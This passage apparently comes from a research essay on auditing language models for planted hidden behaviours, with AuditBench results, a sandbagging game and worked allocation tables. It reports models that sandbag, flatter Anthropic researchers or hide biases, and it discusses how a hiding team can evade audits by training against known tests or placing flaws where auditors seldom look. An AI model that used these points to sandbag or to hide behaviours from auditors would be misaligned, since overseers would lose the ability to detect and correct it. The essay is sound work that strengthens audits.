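| Chat with Petri's summaries | 37 of 64 runs | 41 of 64 runs | 60.9% |

Ordinary chat and Petri are equally good on average, but the worst case is 27 percent for ordinary chat and 58 percent for Petri, so Petri is the better choice against an adaptive hider for these two behaviours. A worst-case figure needs a margin of error, though. If all 14 behaviours had a true rate of 35 percent, the lowest measured rate would still be around 25 percent by chance, with 64 runs each. The worst-case figure also covers only the behaviours that someone thought of planting.

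The evidence supports using several methods with different blind spots. AuditBench includes a model that gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treats everyone else normally. None of the tools that examine internal activity helped to find this behaviour. A tool that makes the model write the user's side of a conversation exposed it in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another, because the invented users kept saying that they worked at Anthropic. Internal methods did well on other models. In one set with a hidden bias against AI regulation, auditing with ordinary chat found the bias in 1 of 16 runs, while auditing with a tool that describes internal activity in plain language found it in 14.

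AuditBench shows that an extra method can hurt real auditors, although it never can in a search game, where the searcher can ignore it. Models that the experimenters had steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the auditor wasted time following these up. When it had Petri's summaries to read, the auditor questioned the model only about a third as often. In the sandbagging game, the human auditors made the opposite mistake and disregarded the probes' correct result on Cedar. It might be better to have a separate auditor for each method and compare their findings at the end, but this would produce more false alarms. If two methods each independently flag 10 percent of harmless models, 19 percent will be flagged by at least one of them.

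The sandbagging game gives some support for keeping tests undisclosed. The methods that the hiding team had trained against failed, while the two it couldn't train against both pointed to Cedar. But the methods differ in many other ways, which could also explain the result. A proper experiment would use the same method against two hiding teams and tell only one of them about it. The false alarms from double negatives also show that a hiding team can sometimes guess how a test works without seeing it.

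Secrecy makes an audit harder for outsiders to check, and Cotra argues that safety standards can't develop if people have to rely on opaque judgement. But as in the earlier games, an auditor can publish the search plan and keep only the draw and the test prompts private. Outside reviewers could see the private part under an agreement, and this access can change their conclusions. METR concluded from examples Anthropic had withheld from the public that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

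None of these studies compared random with fixed selection of tests when auditors lack time to run them all and the hiding team knows the list. In the sandbagging game, the hiding team picked the tasks itself. Organisers could easily test this by telling the hiding team that auditors will examine three of ten tasks, then having one group of auditors draw the three by lot and another use a standard set. Until someone runs such an experiment, the argument for random selection rests on the mathematics. That argument applies mainly when a person plants a behaviour and has to guess what the auditors will do.

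### Effort on implausible regions

Individual failures support spending a minimum effort on every region, but the idea has not been tested directly. The auditors never ran their best test on the task where Oak sandbagged, and Anthropic's first scan did not cover the transcripts containing the fourth incident. In both cases, a little effort there would probably have been enough. However, the auditors' training method needed extra work before it could handle tasks with tools, and a minimum smaller than that set-up work would have achieved nothing.

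Worst-case planning wastes effort on implausible regions, and it can waste a lot when the list of regions is long. Suppose ten plausible regions share 95 percent of the prior equally, and 100 implausible ones share the rest. Every region has a detection rate of 1, and the budget is 20.

| Plan | Detection if the prior is right | Detection in the worst region |
|---|---|---|
| 2 units in each plausible region | 0.821 | 0 |
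| 0.1 units in each implausible region, 1 in each plausible one | 0.605 | 0.095 |
| 2 units on a broad test, 1.8 in each plausible region | 0.813 | 0.095 |

The second plan puts half of the budget into floors and gains very little protection, so an auditor would be right to reject it. The third plan uses a broad test that finds a hider in any of the 110 regions at a rate of 0.05 per unit of effort. It gives the same worst-case protection and lowers the prior-case figure by less than 0.01. The objection is therefore a good one against searching each implausible region separately, but it is much weaker if a single test can cover them all.

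Such tests seem to exist. The AuditBench auditor found the animal-welfare behaviour in 60 of 64 runs just by chatting, without being told which behaviour to look for. Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts began with a simple check for signs of internet access, and Claude needed to read more closely only the 2 percent it flagged. An auditor can also skip regions where an undetected flaw would do little harm, as in the allocation game with unequal stakes.

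Leaving out regions merely because they seem unlikely would be riskier. Doing so is reasonable when searching for a lost object, but a person who plants a behaviour may choose a place because it seems unlikely, and repeated training against an audit pushes surviving flaws towards places the audit seldom covers. The broad test in the example also protects the auditor only if its rate is 0.05 in the region where it works worst. Checking this would require planting behaviours in places the auditors consider implausible and counting how many they find.
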